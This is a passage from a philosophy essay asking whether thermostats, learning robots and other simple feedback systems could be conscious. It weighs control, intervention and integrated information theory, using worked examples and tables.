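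Brette also argues that experience needs change over time. In the television series *Bewitched*, a witch freezes the people around her, and when she releases them they don't notice that time has passed. He thinks time has effectively stopped in the same way for a device that stays in one state. But a thermostat sometimes changes state, and if it senses temperature with a metal strip, the strip bends slightly whenever the room warms or cools. At most, his argument rules out experience in a thermostat during periods when its state doesn't change.

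Brette asks what a tiny scientist inside the thermostat could find out. She sees a signal with two values, which we would call "cold" and "warm", and can observe whether the heater is on. In an ordinary thermostat, the signal determines whether the heater is on, so she really observes only one thing, which switches back and forth. He calls this a "locked-in" thermostat. If she could choose when to turn on the heater, she would discover that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that when she stops, the signal changes back after a time that depends on how long she had been heating. From these regularities she could build something like the concept of temperature.

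The difference is between observing and intervening. An ordinary thermostat never leaves the heater off when its sensor reads 19 °C, so its history contains no evidence about what would happen if it did. Someone can learn this only by sometimes acting independently of the signal, as Bob did when he tossed a coin to decide whether to put the raincoat on Alice. So a thermostat controls the room's temperature but can't learn that it does, and it couldn't store what it learned anyway. This is a good reason to think it has no idea of temperature or of its own effects, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any experience, unless experience requires such an idea.

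### Does control make any difference?

Chalmers uses the thermostat as an example of a simple system, but it isn't obvious that its control of the room matters to his argument. One way to find out is to compare four devices: a thermometer, a heater that a timer turns on for half of every hour, an ordinary thermostat, and a small robot. The robot has to keep itself warm and its battery charged, can't do both at once, and learns from experience when to do each.

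| | Temperature affects it | It affects the temperature | It controls the temperature | It learns from the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Heater on a timer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If information is what matters, as Chalmers proposed in his book, a thermometer is as good a candidate for consciousness as a thermostat. Temperature changes the state of both, and a thermometer that shows many temperatures would have more varied experiences than a thermostat with three states. Someone who thinks control makes a system conscious has to disagree, because only the thermostat controls the temperature.

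In his commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers counts the use of information in controlling behaviour as essential, so he seems to take the second side. But controlling behaviour in this sense means only that the information guides what the system does. A heater that goes by an outdoor thermometer also uses information this way, although it doesn't control the room's temperature. So neither of Chalmers's proposals requires control in the sense of holding something steady against disturbances.

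The idea of intervention doesn't distinguish the thermostat as a candidate for consciousness either. A timer switches the heater on and off regardless of the weather, so its switching comes close to an intervention in Woodward's strict sense. The thermostat's switching doesn't, because cold weather both triggers it and cools the room independently of the heater. If consciousness required strict intervention, the timer would be a better candidate than the thermostat, which few people would accept.

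A control view has one advantage over an informational one, because control doesn't depend on an interpreter. Searle objects that information exists only for someone who can interpret it, as tree rings are information about a tree's age only for someone who can read them. He says the same about thermostats, because something is a thermostat only for someone who uses or interprets it as one. But if you open a window and the heater runs for longer to keep the room near 20 °C, the device is resisting the disturbance whether or not anyone interprets it as a thermostat.

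However, control of the room leaves no mark on the thermostat. McCarthy asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is cold after somebody cuts its wires to the furnace, and he was inclined to say that it does. Suppose we hang two identical thermostats side by side and connect only one to the heater. Both sense the same temperature, and both switch at the same moments, year after year. Only the connected one controls the room:

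Connected: P(room warms | do(switch on)) > P(room warms | do(switch off))

Disconnected: P(room warms | do(switch on)) = P(room warms | do(switch off))

Suppose exactly the same things happen inside two thermostats, but only one is wired to control the room. If that control made a thermostat conscious, only that one would have experiences, and an electrician could transfer them to the other by moving a wire. This is coherent, since a genuine coin and a perfect forgery also differ only in their relations to other things. But it is hard to believe that feelings work this way, and the evidence from people counts against it, because Smith continued to have experiences while curare paralyzed him.

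The learning robot is different. Suppose it estimates how much an hour of heating changes the temperature, compared with an hour without heating. It starts with an estimate of zero and corrects it after each trial:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (observed difference − old estimate)

If the heater really makes a difference of 3 °C an hour, the robot's estimate rises to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 2.6. A second robot whose heater is disconnected will keep measuring no difference, so its estimate will stay near zero. The first robot will learn to heat when it is cold, while the second may stop trying to heat and go to charge its battery. Here control does change what happens inside the robot, much as it did in the spinal cords of Grau's master and yoked rats.

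Control is therefore a more plausible source of experience in things that learn than in thermostats. But once the robot has learned, we could disconnect its heater without immediately changing its estimate. If experience depended on what the robot had learned, the experience would survive the loss of control. Acting would then matter because the robot learns from it, which again supports at most the history version of the intervention requirement. The robot also has competing needs, which Solms thinks thermostats lack. Jonas would probably say that the robot doesn't need anything, since it doesn't cease to exist when its battery runs out.

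### "Even thermostats"

Some people avoid these difficulties by defining consciousness as control. In an online discussion, the writer Gordon Worley proposed that consciousness is closed-loop feedback. When somebody asked whether this included thermostats, he said yes, "even thermostats". He argued that the word "consciousness" is vague and that people disagree about its core meaning, so he offered feedback as a more precise definition that captures this core and fits what we know about the world.

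Kennaway, whose simulations showed how good control hides causes, objected to the form of the argument, which observes that conscious beings have some property P and infers that everything with P is conscious. Worley's P is feedback. Other people have chosen existence, modeling the world, modeling oneself, or communicating with others, and each choice makes a different set of things conscious. The observation gives no reason to prefer one of these properties, because human beings have all of them. The inference is also invalid, in the same way that all humans having hearts doesn't imply that everything with a heart is human.

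Kennaway also asked what Worley was saying about thermostats beyond the fact that they use feedback. If "conscious" just means "uses feedback", thermostats are conscious by definition, but that doesn't tell us whether they feel anything. If the word keeps its usual meaning, Worley needs evidence that feedback and experience go together. The evidence suggests otherwise, because the body uses feedback to regulate blood pressure and many other things that people don't feel.

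### A loop inside the system

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also requires loops for consciousness, but for a different reason. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal power over itself *as a whole*, beyond what its parts have separately. The full calculation is long and has changed between versions of the theory, but a system of two units illustrates the idea.

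Suppose that units A and B can each be on or off, and that at every moment each copies the state the other had a moment before. To measure their causal power, we set them to each of their four joint states equally often and see how much the next state reveals about the one we set. It reveals everything, which is 2 bits. Then we cut the connection from A to B and let B follow a coin toss instead. B's next state now reveals nothing, but A's still reveals what B was, so 1 bit remains. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same effect. In this simplified version, the system's integrated information, φ, is the loss from whichever cut does the least damage:

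φ = bits when intact − most bits that remain after a one-way cut

For comparison, suppose that B copies A but A doesn't receive anything from B:

| | Intact | A to B cut | B to A cut | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only B copies A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the second system, cutting from B to A loses nothing, so φ is zero. φ is also zero in any system, however large, in which signals travel only one way. This is why the theory requires causal loops. The loops have to be inside the system, but they needn't affect anything outside it. In 2014 Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi described a light detector with two units connected in a loop, and classed it as minimally conscious even though it doesn't have to control anything.

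The two units can have a φ of 1 bit without ever changing. If both are off, each keeps copying the other's "off", but φ depends on what *would* happen if someone set them differently. Brette would say that time has stopped for such a system. Tononi and Christof Koch similarly hold that a cortex whose cells were all silent but able to fire could be conscious. So the theory defines consciousness by what interventions on a system would do, without requiring the system itself to intervene in anything.

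Brette wrote that the theory assigns some consciousness to almost everything, including thermostats. A reader, Benoît Girard, replied that the 2014 version would assign none to a thermostat, because signals pass through it in only one direction. Brette answered that this isn't quite true of a thermostat in a room.

Both have a point, because φ depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Inside a basic thermostat, the sensor affects the switch but the switch doesn't affect the sensor, so φ is zero. The gap between the temperatures at which the thermostat switches on and off complicates this, because the switch's position then depends partly on its previous position. Whether that counts as a loop depends on how we divide the mechanism into units.

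If we include the heater and the room, there is a loop. Suppose, for simplicity, that the room is either warm or cold. The heater comes on if the room was cold a moment ago, and the room becomes warm if the heater was on a moment ago. This is the first system in the table with one of the copies reversed, and φ is again 1 bit. The theory would then suggest that the heated room, rather than the thermostat on its wall, is very slightly conscious. But real rooms are more complicated, and under the theory only the most integrated of several overlapping systems can be conscious, so some other collection of parts might qualify instead.

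This result doesn't depend on the loop controlling the temperature. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, the heater comes on when the room is warm and stays off when it is cold, so the thermostat no longer controls the temperature. The two units now copy each other, but φ is the same. Conversely, Adrien Doerig, Michael Herzog and colleagues argued in 2019 that a system without loops can produce the same outputs from the same inputs as a system with loops, at least over a limited time. If so, the theory implies that two machines could control a room equally well even though only one was conscious.

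Many people think integrated information theory attributes consciousness to things that don't have it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that some large, regular networks of logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious. His position is consistent, but to accept it we would have to trust the theory in cases where nobody can check it, and the evidence for the theory comes from human brains.

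### How small could a conscious system be?

Integrated information theory isn't the only theory with this difficulty. In 2007 Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that a network of fewer than ten nerve cells could have the features that many theories of consciousness treat as crucial. They called this the *small network argument*. For instance, two cells can send signals back and forth, and a third can respond to the state of one of them. Either such networks are conscious, or the theories have left something out.

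The argument also applies to theories based on control. Moffat's agent needs little more than two numbers for its energy and water levels, two weights for their urgency, and a rule for choosing between eating and drinking. A few more units could broadcast the weights to several parts of the agent and let those parts affect the weights in return. The learning robot isn't much more complicated. If these additions were enough for experience, a conscious being would be very easy to build.

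Defenders of these theories can accept the conclusion, as Tononi does. They can also say that their theories are meant to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processes in brains like ours, not to list everything that consciousness needs. Similarly, turning the key can explain why one car starts and another doesn't, even though a car also needs an engine to start. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that we can't use the theories to decide whether a thermostat or a small robot is conscious until someone identifies the missing conditions. Adding a minimum size wouldn't help much because one would have to explain what the extra cells do, which is the same problem Chalmers raised about complexity.

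A more cautious approach is to treat the features that theories emphasise as evidence of consciousness rather than as definitions of it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023, updated in 2025), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists indicators drawn from several scientific theories, on the assumption that performing the right computations could be enough for consciousness. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is. Two of them are agency and embodiment. A system has the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. It has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. A thermostat has neither, because it responds to feedback without learning from it and has no model of what its heater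 does. The learning robot has the agency indicator and a simple form of the embodiment one, so it is a better candidate than the thermostat. It is still a poor candidate, because it lacks most of the other indicators and even a system with all of them might feel nothing.
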